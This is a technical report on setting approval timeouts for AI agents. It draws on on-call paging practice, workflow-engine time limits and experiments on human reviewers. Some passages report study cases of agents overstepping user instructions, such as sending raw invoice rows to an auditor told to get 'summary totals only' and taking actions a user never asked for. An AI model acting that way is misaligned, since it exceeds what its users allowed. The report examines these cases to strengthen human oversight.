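A company that needs answers outside working hours can put someone on call. When monitoring software detects a fault, it pages the engineer on duty by app, text message or phone call. It keeps trying until she acknowledges the alert, and if she doesn't, it pages someone else. *DeepTriage* (2020), a paper on routing incidents in cloud services, describes a typical roster with a primary and a secondary engineer, whom the software calls only for high-priority incidents. Engineers typically have two to three days for incidents at the lowest severity level.

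On-call teams have worked to explicit time limits for years. Many of the published limits are targets or software settings, so copying them would mean basing a timeout on how fast a company hopes people will answer, rather than how fast they do.

### Targets and default settings

Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of its book on running large services, gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. To meet the target, an engineer must be ready to work on the system, not just acknowledge the page. Some teams are stricter, and an engineer who worked on part of Google's network infrastructure recalls having 3 minutes after a page to be at a computer fixing the problem. GitLab's *Understanding the Basics* gives specialists 15 minutes to respond when first responders call them in for help.

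PagerDuty, a widely used paging product, waits 30 minutes by default before moving a page to the next person, according to its documentation, *Escalation Policy Basics*. PagerDuty calls this wait the "escalation timeout", though in this report's terms it is an escalation step. *Being On-Call*, PagerDuty's advice to on-call teams, recommends 5 minutes instead, because someone who can't acknowledge a page by then probably can't deal with the incident either. With three people in the chain, an unacknowledged page runs out of people to notify after 90 minutes at the default setting and 15 minutes at the recommended one.

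Atlassian's *How do escalations work in Opsgenie?* describes a default that pages the next person after 5 minutes and the whole team after 10. Datadog's *Escalation Policies* uses 5 minutes in its example and allows steps as short as one minute.

| Source | Time | Status | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, network team | 3 minutes | Target | Be at a computer, fixing the problem |
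| Google, general | 5 or 30 minutes | Typical targets | Be ready to work on the system |
| GitLab | 15 minutes | Target for specialists | Respond |
| PagerDuty, product | 30 minutes | Default step | Acknowledge, resolve or reassign |
| PagerDuty, advice | 5 minutes | Recommended step | Acknowledge |
| Atlassian | 5 minutes, then 10 | Default steps | Acknowledge or close |
| Datadog | 5 minutes | Example step | Acknowledge |

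### How an uptime promise sets the target

The short targets come from promises about how much of the time a service will work. The outage that a promise allows is:

allowed outage = (1 − promised availability) × length of the period

Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a promise of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of outage, which matches Google's *Availability Table*. A promise of 99.99% allows about 4.3 minutes.

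The downtime allowed by a service's availability target has to cover detecting the fault, reaching an engineer and repairing it. Suppose a service with a 99.9% target, which allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, has two outages a month, and each takes 3 minutes to detect and 10 to repair. Each outage can last 21.6 minutes, which leaves 8.6 minutes for the engineer to respond, so a five-minute response target is reasonable. At 99.99%, a single outage with the same detection and repair times would last at least 13 minutes, three times the monthly allowance, even if the engineer responded instantly.

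Google gives the example of a system that needs 99.99% availability over a quarter, which allows about 13 minutes of downtime, and concludes that engineers must react within minutes. It calls the example simplistic, and a 13-minute response would leave no time for the repair. At 99.999%, the quarterly allowance is about 80 seconds. *On-Call*, a chapter in a later Google book, suggests that such systems may have to repair themselves.

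The target also depends on how a company counts an outage. *Embracing Risk* explains that Google usually measures the share of requests that succeed, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working. With steady traffic, a fault that makes 10% of requests fail would take over seven hours to use up the 43-minute allowance.

This arithmetic doesn't apply when an agent's pause harms nobody. During an outage, customers lose something every minute until an engineer arrives. When an agent is waiting for permission to delete 300 test records, the shop stays open and the wait doesn't use up any of the uptime allowance. A five-minute limit would prevent no harm in that case, and it would expire before most useful answers arrived.

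On-call teams already leave non-urgent work until working hours. In one of Google's examples, a failing database backup for a service that hasn't launched yet pages nobody, and the team deals with it during working hours. Evernote, a note-taking company whose on-call system is described in the same chapter, leaves faults that don't affect customers until the next business day. Most approval requests can probably wait in the same way.

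The uptime allowance matters if the agent is asking to fix an outage. Suppose it asks to restart a failed payment server and waits 20 minutes for permission. Under a 99.9% uptime promise, that wait uses almost half the month's allowance. A page is appropriate here, and the step lengths should be calculated the same way as for a human repair.

### How fast people respond to pages

PagerDuty's *The State of Digital Operations* (2021) analysed records from the company's own customers, mostly from January 2019 to April 2021. Among accounts that had used the product for five years, the larger ones cut their mean time to acknowledge an incident from six minutes to under four. Very small businesses improved less. Companies where more people used the phone app had acknowledgement times 40 to 50% shorter, though they may have been better organised in other ways.

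These means may leave out the slowest responses. PagerDuty counts an incident as critical only if someone acknowledged it within four hours and resolved it within 24. If the means use the same definition, they exclude every page that someone slept through until morning. If 2% of pages took ten hours, including them would raise a four-minute mean to about 16 minutes.

For *What does good incident management look like?*, incident.io, another maker of incident software, analysed over 100,000 incidents and timed the gap between the alert and the first message a person wrote in the incident's chat channel. The median was 4.1 minutes at companies with fewer than 250 employees and 4.7 minutes at those with 1,000 or more. It was nearly twice as long overnight. This measure overstates the response time when an engineer starts work before writing a message.

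In the same data, the typical company escalated 16 or 17% of pages because the first person didn't respond. Some of these people were out of signal, some didn't realise they were on call, and some had set up email as their only alert. Each company chooses how long to wait before escalating, so the figure doesn't show how many pages remain unanswered after a given number of minutes.

*Evaluating the Impact of Emergency Department Length of Stay* reports that the average time consultants at a military training hospital took to call back fell from 55 minutes to 20 after the hospital introduced a standard paging procedure. This was a before-and-after comparison over a few weeks, so other changes may have helped, but it suggests that response times depend heavily on what the organisation asks for.

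An approver who isn't on call will be much slower than these engineers, who carry a loud phone and have agreed to stay near a laptop. In the Yahoo email data, only about a third of replies came within 15 minutes. If the agent's request arrives as an ordinary email, a five-minute step will usually end before the approver replies.

### Acknowledging is quicker than deciding

In PagerDuty, acknowledging an incident stops the escalation but leaves the incident open. It means only that someone is working on the problem, and finding out what is wrong takes longer. In incident.io's data, the median time from the alert until a team confirmed that an incident was real was 13.0 minutes at the smallest companies and 19.9 at the largest, three to four times as long as the first message took. At Adobe, according to *Agentic Observability* (2026), on-call engineers took 18 minutes on average to assess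 an alert by hand, while support analysts, who knew less about each service, took 33.

An agent with a single timer has to compromise between the time a reviewer needs to notice a request and the time they need to check it. Five minutes is long enough to notice a request but too short to check 300 records. Thirty minutes may be long enough to check them, but if nobody has seen the request, the agent waits half an hour before it tries someone else.

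A two-stage timer avoids the compromise. It gives the approver a short time to acknowledge the request and, once she has, a longer time to decide. The earlier example in which 20% of requests go unseen shows how much this can save. With one timer, the best timeout was 52 minutes and the average gain was $190 per request. Now suppose that everyone who sees a request acknowledges it within five minutes. The agent can use its fallback after five minutes if it has heard nothing, and otherwise wait for the decision. The average gain becomes:

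0.8 × $271 − 0.2 × $10 = $215

The approvers are no faster than before. The extra $25 comes mostly from spending $10 instead of $104 on each request that nobody sees.

The second limit matters because people forget things they have acknowledged. An engineer woken at 03:00 may acknowledge the alert and fall asleep again, which stops the escalation even though she hasn't started work. PagerDuty's *Configurable Service Settings* describes an acknowledgement timeout, off by default, that alerts people again after a set time. incident.io's *Repeating acknowledged escalations* describes a similar option that restarts the escalation chain if the alert is still firing. An approval request has no fault that software can check, so the agent has to keep its second timer running until it gets a decision.

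In the earlier example with the auditors, the agent asks for approval at 16:00 and must start its fallback by 17:10. It could give the engineer until 16:05 to acknowledge the request, then her deputy until 16:10. Whoever acknowledges gets 30 minutes to decide. If the deputy acknowledges at 16:10 and hasn't decided by 16:40, the agent still has half an hour to ask the engineer again. If neither has acknowledged by 16:10, the agent can page them each in turn again or start its fallback an hour early.

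### When nobody in the chain answers

Suppose three people each have 10 minutes to respond, and each does so with a probability of 0.8. If their failures are independent, the chance that nobody has responded after 30 minutes is:

(1 − 0.8)³ = 0.008, or 0.8%

This assumes that the pages arrive. If the paging service itself fails 2% of the time, nobody hears anything in those cases, and the chance rises to:

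0.02 + 0.98 × 0.008 = 0.028, or 2.8%

Most of the remaining risk comes from the paging service. Adding a fourth person would lengthen the chain to 40 minutes and lower the risk only to 2.2%. Sending every page through a second, independent service that also fails 2% of the time would lower it to just over 0.8% without adding any wait.

People's failures aren't fully independent either. All three may be asleep, on the same flight or at the same company meeting. Suppose each person's chance of responding drops to 50% on one occasion in ten and is 83.3% the rest of the time. The average is still 80%, but even if the paging service always works, the chance that nobody responds is now 1.7%, about twice the original figure. A deputy in another office may therefore add more protection than one at the next desk, as long as she can make the decision.

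Shorter steps can make a chain faster and more reliable if most people who respond do so early. Suppose 75% of people respond within 5 minutes and 80% within 10. Four people with 5 minutes each leave 0.4% of requests unanswered after 20 minutes, compared with 0.8% after 30 minutes for the original three with 10 minutes each. The shorter steps interrupt slightly more people, an average of 1.33 per request instead of 1.24.

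When nobody responds by the end of the escalation chain, PagerDuty leaves the incident with the last person and stops sending alerts. Datadog can mark the page as resolved once all the steps and repeats have run, and Opsgenie can close the alert. Closing an alert about a fault may be harmless, since the fault itself doesn't change. But an agent that treats "resolved" as permission would act on a request that nobody read. An agent that uses ordinary paging software should therefore use its own fallback when the chain runs out.

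### The burden on the people who answer

The five-minute target restricts what an engineer can do even when nothing breaks. According to Google, she can't travel and must keep a charged laptop with network access within arm's reach. With a 30-minute target, she can run a quick errand or make a short commute. Work that can wait for office hours doesn't restrict her at all.

Responding quickly at all hours also takes a lot of people. Google limits on-call duty to 25% of an engineer's time and assumes two engineers are on duty at once, so a team in a single location needs at least eight engineers, each on call one week in four. A company where only two people understand the customer database can't get a good decision about it within minutes at any hour without wearing them out.

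Google also sets a maximum of two incidents per 12-hour shift, because each takes about six hours on average, including finding the cause and preventing a repeat. An approval that takes five minutes is much less work, so this limit doesn't apply directly. But Google also warns that low-priority alerts every hour or so disrupt other work, and that tired engineers may then pay too little attention to a serious one. It gives no figures for this effect. Unimportant alerts are common. The typical company in incident.io's data had between 11 and 34 alerts for each real incident, depending on its size.

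Doctors often receive far more pages than Google would allow. *Is it time to rethink how we page physicians?* found that surgical and neurology services at The Ottawa Hospital received a page every 46 minutes on average, or about 16 in 12 hours. Between midnight and 06:00, they received one about every 80 minutes. The comparison with Google's limit of two incidents is rough because several pages may concern the same patient.

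Night pages are common in software too. At the typical company in incident.io's data, 23.2% of pages arrived during sleeping hours. The burden is very uneven. PagerDuty found that the median responder in the United States had two interruptions a month outside working hours in 2020, while one at the 90th percentile had 19. At Honeycomb, a software company with about 20 people on call, two engineers handled nearly half of the pages over one period, partly to let colleagues on the West Coast sleep.

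People who get more of these interruptions are also more likely to leave. PagerDuty found that users whose companies later deleted their accounts dealt with an off-hours incident every 12 days, compared with every 15 days for those who stayed. The link was statistically significant, but a deleted account is only a proxy for a resignation, and teams with many night incidents may be unpleasant to work in for other reasons.

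A company can include this burden when it decides whether an agent may wake someone. Suppose the agent has a question at 03:00, the engineer starts work at 09:00, and the company puts the cost of waking her at $100. If the delay costs $2 an hour, holding the request until morning costs $12, so the agent should let her sleep. At $40 an hour, holding it costs $240, and a page is worthwhile if she is likely to answer it well. The break-even point is about $17 an hour, ignoring the few minutes she needs to respond. It would be higher if she decides less carefully when half asleep, and Google warns that stress makes on-call engineers more likely to act on habit than to think a problem through.

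Increment's *Crafting sustainable on-call rotations* describes a tool from the online marketplace Etsy that counts how many alerts woke someone and how many needed any action. The equivalent for approval requests is the share of night-time answers that differed from the fallback action. If the engineer gets up 20 times and 19 of her answers match the fallback, the interruptions cost $2,000 in lost sleep and changed one outcome.

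## Time limits in workflow engines

If the company lets the engineer sleep, its agent has to keep the request open from 03:00 until 09:00 and then resume the task where it stopped. Workflow engines, which run long jobs and record each finished step, can do this with few computing resources. But their own time limits can end the wait earlier or later than the company intended.

### How an agent waits without running

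*Building AI Agents That Wait For Humans* (Sattiraju, 2026) presents a sample program for a nearly identical situation, in which an agent diagnoses a fault at 02:00, proposes a repair, and waits for an engineer to review it at 09:00. The engine saves the result of every step. When the agent needs approval, the program pauses until the engineer decides or a 72-hour timer expires, whichever comes first. The engine unloads the paused program, so it uses no computing power while it waits, and the wait continues even if the server restarts.

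When the engineer presses "approve", the engine reruns the program from the beginning. It uses the saved results instead of repeating finished steps, so the program soon reaches the point where it paused and reads the decision. Because of these reruns, Sattiraju warns developers to take the time from the engine's record, never from the computer's clock. Otherwise, a deadline of "72 hours from now" could move every time the program restarted.

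The saved data must also be small. Sattiraju's engine rejects anything over 16 KB, so a list of 300 records of 100 characters each would be too large. The program has to store such a list elsewhere for at least as long as the request stays open.

AWS charges nothing extra for a pause of up to a year in Step Functions, its workflow engine. For the database agent, durable waiting would save only the $0.40 an hour that the reserved machine costs, so it hardly changes how long that agent should wait.

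A paused job can take a while to resume after approval. According to Cloudflare's *Limits* documentation, paused jobs don't count towards a customer's limit on concurrent jobs, so millions can wait at the same time. But if the customer has already reached that limit when an approval arrives, the job joins a queue. An agent with an 18:00 deadline needs to leave time for this.

The alternative is to keep a connection open and the program in memory until the reply arrives. The wait then ends if anything closes the connection or stops the program. Microsoft's *Handling Long-Running Operations with Background Responses* (2026) warns that such a connection may time out, or fail silently and lose all progress. That warning concerns slow models, but the same problem occurs when a person takes a long time to reply.

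These limits are technical and often short. AWS stops a program on Lambda, its service for running short tasks, after 15 minutes. ankitbko (2026) reports that Microsoft Foundry, a service for building and running agents, shuts down a hosted agent's process after about 15 minutes without a request. The agent's saved files survive, but everything in memory is lost, so a two-hour timer kept there would never fire, as in the AWS session described earlier.

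### Defaults, samples and maximums

Three kinds of timeout value are easy to confuse: the default, which applies when the developer sets nothing; sample values, which appear in example code; and the hard maximum, which nobody can exceed. Two of Cloudflare's sample values for human approval differ by a factor of 672. Its *Human-in-the-loop patterns* gives the approver of an expense claim seven days, while *Events and parameters* uses 15 minutes in an example named "wait for human approval". *Events and parameters* also gives the default, which is 24 hours.

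AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* explains that a step waiting for approval keeps waiting until the whole run reaches its maximum duration. *Step Functions service quotas* lists that maximum as one year for standard workflows. The cheaper "express" workflows run for at most five minutes and can't wait for an outside reply, so they are unsuitable for approvals.

Microsoft describes agents that can wait "hours, days, or weeks" for approval without using computing power. But ankitbko notes that Foundry deletes a hosted agent's session, including its files, after 30 days. A longer wait would need its state stored outside the session.

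Several older products also have approval steps. GitHub Actions runs tests and releases for software projects, and GitHub lists separate limits for an approval and for the whole run. CodePipeline, Amazon's release service, allows approval timeouts from five minutes to 60 days. Power Automate, which automates office tasks, has a 30-day limit that Jones (2026) checked against Microsoft's documentation in August. Microsoft Entra can give employees temporary administrator rights, and approvers have exactly 24 hours to grant them.

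| Product | Default | Sample value | Hard maximum | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal's agent example | – | 5 minutes | None; can wait indefinitely | The agent cancels the action |
| Cloudflare Workflows | 24 hours | 15 minutes; 7 days | 365 days | The 7-day sample reports an error and stops |
| AWS Step Functions, standard | Waits until the maximum | 10 minutes without a signal | 1 year | The step or run fails |
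| Microsoft durable agents | – | 72 hours | Waits of weeks possible | The sample returns "expired" |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted agents | – | – | 30 days per session | Foundry deletes the session's state |
| GitHub Actions | 30 days | – | 30 days per approval, 35 per run | The job fails or GitHub cancels the run |
| AWS CodePipeline | 7 days | – | 60 days | The step fails and the release stops |
| Power Automate | – | – | 30 days per run | The approval times out with the run |
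| Microsoft Entra | 24 hours | – | 24 hours | The employee must submit a new request |

All the products in the table stop, fail or refuse when time runs out. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, documentation for agents that work with factory equipment, describes a default that approves the action instead. Those agents ask for approval only if a company turns that feature on. If the company doesn't also set its own timeout, the agent waits five minutes and then acts "as if a person approved it". With that default, the agent that asked to delete 300 records would delete them at 16:05. For actions such as deleting records, HiveMQ advises companies to choose refusal when time runs out, and its example allows ten minutes.

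### The shortest timer wins

An approval usually waits inside several other time limits, and the first to run out ends the wait. If another limit has length *L* and started *e* before the request, it has *L* − *e* left. The longest possible wait is therefore:

actual limit = the smallest of the chosen timeout and every *L* − *e*

GitHub's 35-day limit on a run includes time spent waiting for approvals. If a release needs two approvals and the first takes 20 days, the second can wait at most 15 days, even though GitHub allows 30 days for each.

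How long an agent can wait for approval can also depend on when it asks. GitHub's built-in approval step comes before the job starts, so the wait doesn't count toward the six-hour limit for jobs on GitHub's machines. If a script asks for approval after the job has started, the whole job, including the wait, has to finish within six hours.

Power Automate also counts its 30-day limit from the start of the run. SharePoint Europe's *How to Overcome the Power Automate Approvals 30 days Limit* therefore sets the approval timeout to 29 days and 23 hours, leaving an hour for the fallback. This works only if the wait begins almost immediately. If the run spends two hours preparing the request, it reaches the 30-day limit before the approval times out, and the fallback never runs.

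Microsoft's *Long-lived approvals and flows on Common Data Service* (2019) describes how to avoid the 30-day limit by splitting the approval into two runs. The first run sends the request and stores it in a database, and the second can act on the answer even after the first has timed out. The request can then stay open for longer than 30 days, but a company that still wants a timeout needs a separate scheduled check.

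A workflow engine can impose a time limit even when the developer chooses no timeout. According to AWS's *Setting timeout values in Amazon SWF*, documentation for an older workflow engine, a timeout set to "NONE" still expires after a year. SST, a toolkit for building applications on Amazon's cloud, gives most Step Functions tasks a default timeout of 99,999,999 seconds. That is over three years, so AWS's one-year maximum always takes effect first.

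When an approval request runs inside a larger step, the step's time limit should exceed the request's by at least the time the agent's fallback needs. Otherwise, the step may expire first, and the agent may get stuck instead of using its fallback. In *Human-in-the-Loop*, a sample program for Temporal's engine, an agent asks permission to send an email. The request can wait for 23 hours, and the email step that contains it can run for 24. If the developer reversed those limits, the email step could expire while the request stayed open, and the agent could never take another turn.

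Delivering the approval email also uses up part of the time limit. Microsoft's *Email notifications in PIM* reports that 90% of Entra's approval emails take three to ten minutes, and a few take up to 15. This delay hardly matters with a 24-hour limit, but with a five-minute timeout, many approvers would receive the email after the request had timed out.

### When the saved work disappears first

A request can remain open after the data it depends on has been deleted. CircleCI, another service that tests and releases software, gives approvers 90 days, according to its documentation page *Understanding Approval Jobs*, but keeps the files from earlier steps for only 15. If someone approves on day 20, CircleCI accepts the approval, but any later step that needs those files fails. The useful timeout for such a release is therefore under 15 days.

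The approval system can lose its own data in the same way. In Step Functions, the system that collects the answer must send back a token identifying the paused step. AWS recommends setting an expiry time on stored tokens so that old ones don't accumulate. If a company stored the token for an hour and the engineer answered after two, the system would have her decision but couldn't resume the agent.

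Engines also delete the history of finished runs. AWS keeps it for 90 days by default for standard workflows, and Cloudflare keeps it for 3 to 30 days. Microsoft notes that Power Automate's history lasts about as long as the longest run, which makes a timed-out approval hard to trace. A company that wants to know how long its approvers took should copy the times elsewhere before the engine deletes them.

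### Timers that don't fire by themselves

Sattiraju's engine wakes the program when the 72 hours are over, but some frameworks don't do this automatically. Agno, a toolkit for building agents, has "no background timer" and checks the limit only when the application calls `continue_run()`, according to its *Timeout* documentation.

Suppose the database agent uses Agno with a five-minute limit, and the company's application calls that function only when someone opens the approval page. The agent requests approval at 16:00, and everyone goes home without looking. The limit passes at 16:05, but the timeout takes effect only when the engineer opens the page at 09:00 the next morning, 17 hours after the request.

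The delay matters most when the fallback is to proceed. Agno's example approves an email automatically after five minutes. An agent using that setting could send the email the following morning, after its information had gone out of date.

A scheduled check solves this. Agno gives each request a `timeout_at` time, so the application can arrange to call the function then. If the application instead checks all open requests every ten minutes, the fallback will fire five minutes late on average and up to ten. That delay is fine for a two-hour timeout, but on average it doubles a five-minute one.

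In other products the developer has to write the timer. AWS says that when an agent built with its Bedrock Agents service asks a user for confirmation, the application that called the agent is responsible for timeouts and escalation. Without a timer in the application, the request has no time limit. Agno also sets no timeout unless the developer asks for one.

### Heartbeats and reminders

A heartbeat is a regular signal from a program that it is still working. Suppose an agent sends an approval request at 16:00 with a two-hour timeout, and the approval application crashes at 16:02. Without heartbeats, the agent waits until 18:00. If it expects a heartbeat every ten minutes, it can detect the failure by about 16:12 and send the request another way.

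Heartbeats show that a program is running, not that a person has seen the request. In AWS's example, the waiting step fails after ten minutes without a heartbeat. If a developer copied that setting and the approval application sent no heartbeats, the engineer would have only ten minutes to decide. AWS's *send-task-heartbeat* explains that each heartbeat resets the heartbeat clock but not the task's overall timeout, so heartbeats can't extend the wait beyond that timeout.

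The program that sends heartbeats can fail for unrelated reasons. In *Step functions task token expires after 6.5h*, a question on AWS's support forum, a user had set an eight-hour timeout and was sending regular heartbeats. The heartbeats failed after 6 hours and 35 minutes with an expired security token error. Raising the timeout to ten hours made no difference.

Cloudflare's guide schedules a reminder to the approver after four hours and an escalation to a manager after 24. Before sending either, the code checks that the request is still waiting. This schedule fits the guide's seven-day timeout, but with a 24-hour timeout the manager would hear about the request just as it expired. The four-hour delay also includes time outside working hours, so the reminder for a request sent at 16:00 arrives at 20:00.

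For agents that run repeatedly, HiveMQ recommends matching the timeout to the interval between runs. An agent that checks a machine every ten minutes and waits up to an hour for each answer could have six requests open at once, possibly all about the same fault. The agent could instead keep one request open and update it, which lets the timeout stay long enough for someone to answer.

### Testing the timeout

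The simplest way to test a time limit is to send a request and not answer it. Temporal suggests this for its five-minute example, and SharePoint Europe shortens its limit from almost 30 days to one minute for testing. This confirms that the fallback runs, but it can miss several of the faults above.

Agno's *Confirmation Timeout Example* sets a 10-second limit, waits 11 seconds and then calls `continue_run()` itself, and the step is skipped as intended. But this test would pass even if the company's real application never called the function. A better test sends the request, leaves the application alone and checks whether the fallback runs on time.

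A one-minute test also won't show what happens when credentials expire after six hours or files disappear after 15 days. The company can shorten those limits for the test too, or run one full-length test before relying on the timeout. It should restart the server during the wait, since a restart erases a timer held only in memory.

Two more cases are worth testing: an approval that arrives just after the timeout, which should have no effect, and a crash immediately after the approved action. In *Human-in-the-Loop*, an automatic retry after such a crash would ask for approval again and could send the same email twice, so the sample turns retries off for that step.

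### What the defaults are evidence of

AWS says its quotas exist to stop a badly configured workflow from using up the system's resources. That is a good reason to set a maximum, but it is unrelated to how long a person needs to respond. The defaults are mostly round numbers such as 24 hours and seven days, which are easy to remember and probably suit many customers. Upstash, another workflow provider, also uses seven days.

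These time limits can change even when the way people respond does not. In *CodePipeline Approval Stage Timeout Configuration*, a user asks AWS whether customers will be able to set the timeout, and the reply says it is fixed at seven days. AWS now lets customers choose the timeout, but its *Add a manual approval action to a stage* still describes only the seven-day limit.

The same default can perform very differently across the earlier examples. The next table gives the average gain per request over using the fallback immediately, when an answer is worth $300. The last column is for a request that nobody is waiting on, where delay costs only $1 an hour.

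| Timeout | Falling rate, $2 a minute | 20% never seen, $2 a minute | Falling rate, $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $92 | $62 | $100 |
| 24 hours | $198 | −$359 | $297 |
| 7 days | $161 | −$3,815 | $299 |
| 30 days | $133 | −$17,063 | $299 |
| Best timeout | $226 (140 minutes) | $190 (52 minutes) | $299 (12 days) |

A seven-day timeout is nearly optimal when nobody needs the result soon. It is a very bad choice when people are waiting and one request in five reaches nobody, because each unseen request costs $20,160 before the agent gives up. A five-minute timeout loses money in none of the three cases, but it gives up at least 59% of the possible gain in each.

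## Experiments on deciding against a time limit

So far, we have assumed that an answer is worth $300 whether the engineer checked the request carefully or rushed it. But a short timeout can make answers worse as well as less frequent, because with one minute left she might approve a deletion that she would have rejected after ten minutes of checking.

### What a countdown does to judgement

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 people solved logic puzzles by following a list of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. Some participants saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle and others saw no timer. When the countdown reached zero, the numbers turned red and went negative, but nothing else happened. Among people working without AI advice, the countdown still cut the average time per puzzle from 86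 to 44 seconds and the average score from 0.66 to 0.51 out of 1.

Other participants saw an AI's recommendation with each puzzle. The countdown barely lowered their average score (from 0.77 to 0.74), because following the AI was quick and usually right. But when the AI recommended a wrong or second-best medicine, they followed it 59% of the time with the countdown and 41% without it. An approval request also includes a recommendation, the agent's proposed action. Because most proposals are good, a company that checked only its approvers' overall accuracy could miss a rise in bad approvals under a time limit.

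The countdown did less harm when participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In that case, they followed the AI's bad advice 44% of the time with the countdown and 36% without it. The approval page for the database request could similarly have the engineer mark any real customers among a few of the 300 records before seeing the agent's conclusion.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. After working with the timers, participants stayed fast without them. Tight limits on trivial requests might therefore lead engineers to hurry through serious ones too.

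In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, the expert replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one. The time limit didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

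*Offloading Score* (2026) treats the link between time pressure and reliance on tools as firm enough to use in testing a new measure, and predicts that programmers with one hour for a task will rely on AI more than those with four. But Rosbach and colleagues cite studies that found opposite effects, and *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes two experiments that seem to conflict. Extra time helped people move away from an AI's wrong prediction in one, but made them more likely to accept the AI's advice in the other. The difference may be that people saw the AI's prediction first in one experiment and made their own decision first in the other. Hurried people seem to stay with whatever came first, which in an approval request is the agent's proposal.

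People who take longer to decide don't always decide more carefully. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to follow the AI's wrong advice more often.

### Consent and veto in aviation

Aviation researchers distinguish management by consent, where automation acts only after a pilot agrees, from management by exception, where it acts unless someone steps in. For an approval request, the fallback "refuse" corresponds to management by consent and "proceed" to management by exception.

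Requiring consent doesn't ensure that anyone spots the problem. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots often missed conflicts in what the automation proposed, especially conflicts in how it would carry out an instruction from air traffic control. In a related experiment, 30 pilots flew eight simulated descents, each with a different conflict, and often failed to notice them, particularly when pressed for time. The engineer could likewise agree that test data should be deleted without noticing that the agent's list includes a real customer.

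Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied management by exception with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers. In the system they examined, aircraft have more freedom over their flight paths and the controller handles the exceptions. They describe a dilemma for the controller, who may block a harmless manoeuvre by stepping in early but has less time to act after waiting to be sure.

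In a survey of 206 airline pilots, most wanted to keep control, and the pilots strongly preferred management by consent. They leaned towards management by exception when time was short or the workload was high, although they would then have had the least time to veto an action.

The length of the timeout affects the two arrangements differently. If *A* is the share of requests answered in time and *m* is the share of bad requests that the approver lets through, the share of bad actions that go ahead is:

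with consent: *A* × *m*

with a veto: *A* × *m* + (1 − *A*)

In the invented records, engineers answered 60% of requests within ten minutes and 85% within two hours. Suppose they let through a quarter of the bad requests they answered. With a veto, extending the timeout from ten minutes to two hours cuts the share of bad actions that go ahead from 55% to 36%. With consent, the share rises from 15% to 21%, because the engineers have time to approve more requests, including bad ones. But if the ten-minute limit makes them hurry and let through 40% of the bad requests they answer, the share with consent is 24% at ten minutes, higher than the 21% at two hours.

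### How many harmful actions reviewers approve

Recent experiments with AI agents have mostly recorded how long reviewers took instead of limiting their time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each used one of four approval screens to judge 12 requests, half of them harmful. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", and the agent asked to send a file it had filled with raw invoice rows.

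| What the screen showed | Median time | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action as well | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which took longer to read. A reviewer with only 20 seconds left couldn't make much use of a full log.

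In the earlier deletion example, asking is better than refusing only if the engineer catches more than 95.5% of bad deletions. The volunteers caught about 76% with the best of the four screens. If the engineer did no better, her approvals would gain about $77 per request from good deletions and lose $484 from bad ones, so the agent should refuse without asking. If the fallback is to proceed, her answer is still worth about $1,500. An engineer who knows the database should do better than volunteers judging made-up cases, but she will see far fewer harmful requests, which could make her less alert.

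In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action, spent about 8 seconds on each, and approved 40% of the seven excessive actions. In another group, a model let eight actions through and people decided on the other ten. They spent about 12 seconds on each but approved 46% of the excessive actions, so fewer prompts and more time per prompt didn't help. Some of the excessive actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and participants may have welcomed them.

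Professional programmers don't always examine actions closely either. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. A time limit based on how long these developers take to approve actions would be too short for a proper check.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a proper check takes. Its 36 participants worked with a coding agent on six short programming tasks, two of which contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, spending an average of 10.8 minutes on those tasks and 5.8 minutes on the ones where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code. When participants missed a defect, they rated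 their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so people who need more time often don't know it.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants using a new screen design found an agent's errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A company whose reviewers answer faster after a redesign should therefore check their error rate before shortening the timeout.

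### When reviewers get tired

Repeated requests can wear down even a careful reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this by assuming that a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some number of requests, *C*, and then gets steadily worse. For the *n*th request, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With *C* = 25, the chance is 60% by the 45th request, and it never falls below 20%. Turan applied the model to 125 proposed actions. When the reviewer received only the riskiest 64%, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when the reviewer received all 125.

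Turan points out that this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue, and says it is a reason to study real people. Turan also acknowledges that the model is optimistic about fresh reviewers. Yan's participants judged at most 18 actions, fewer than the 25 that the model's reviewer handles perfectly, and still approved many they hadn't asked for.

If the model were right, the best timeout would depend on how many requests the engineer had already answered. In the deletion example with refusal as the fallback, her catch rate falls below the required 95.5% at the 28th request, so from then on the agent should refuse without waiting for her answer.

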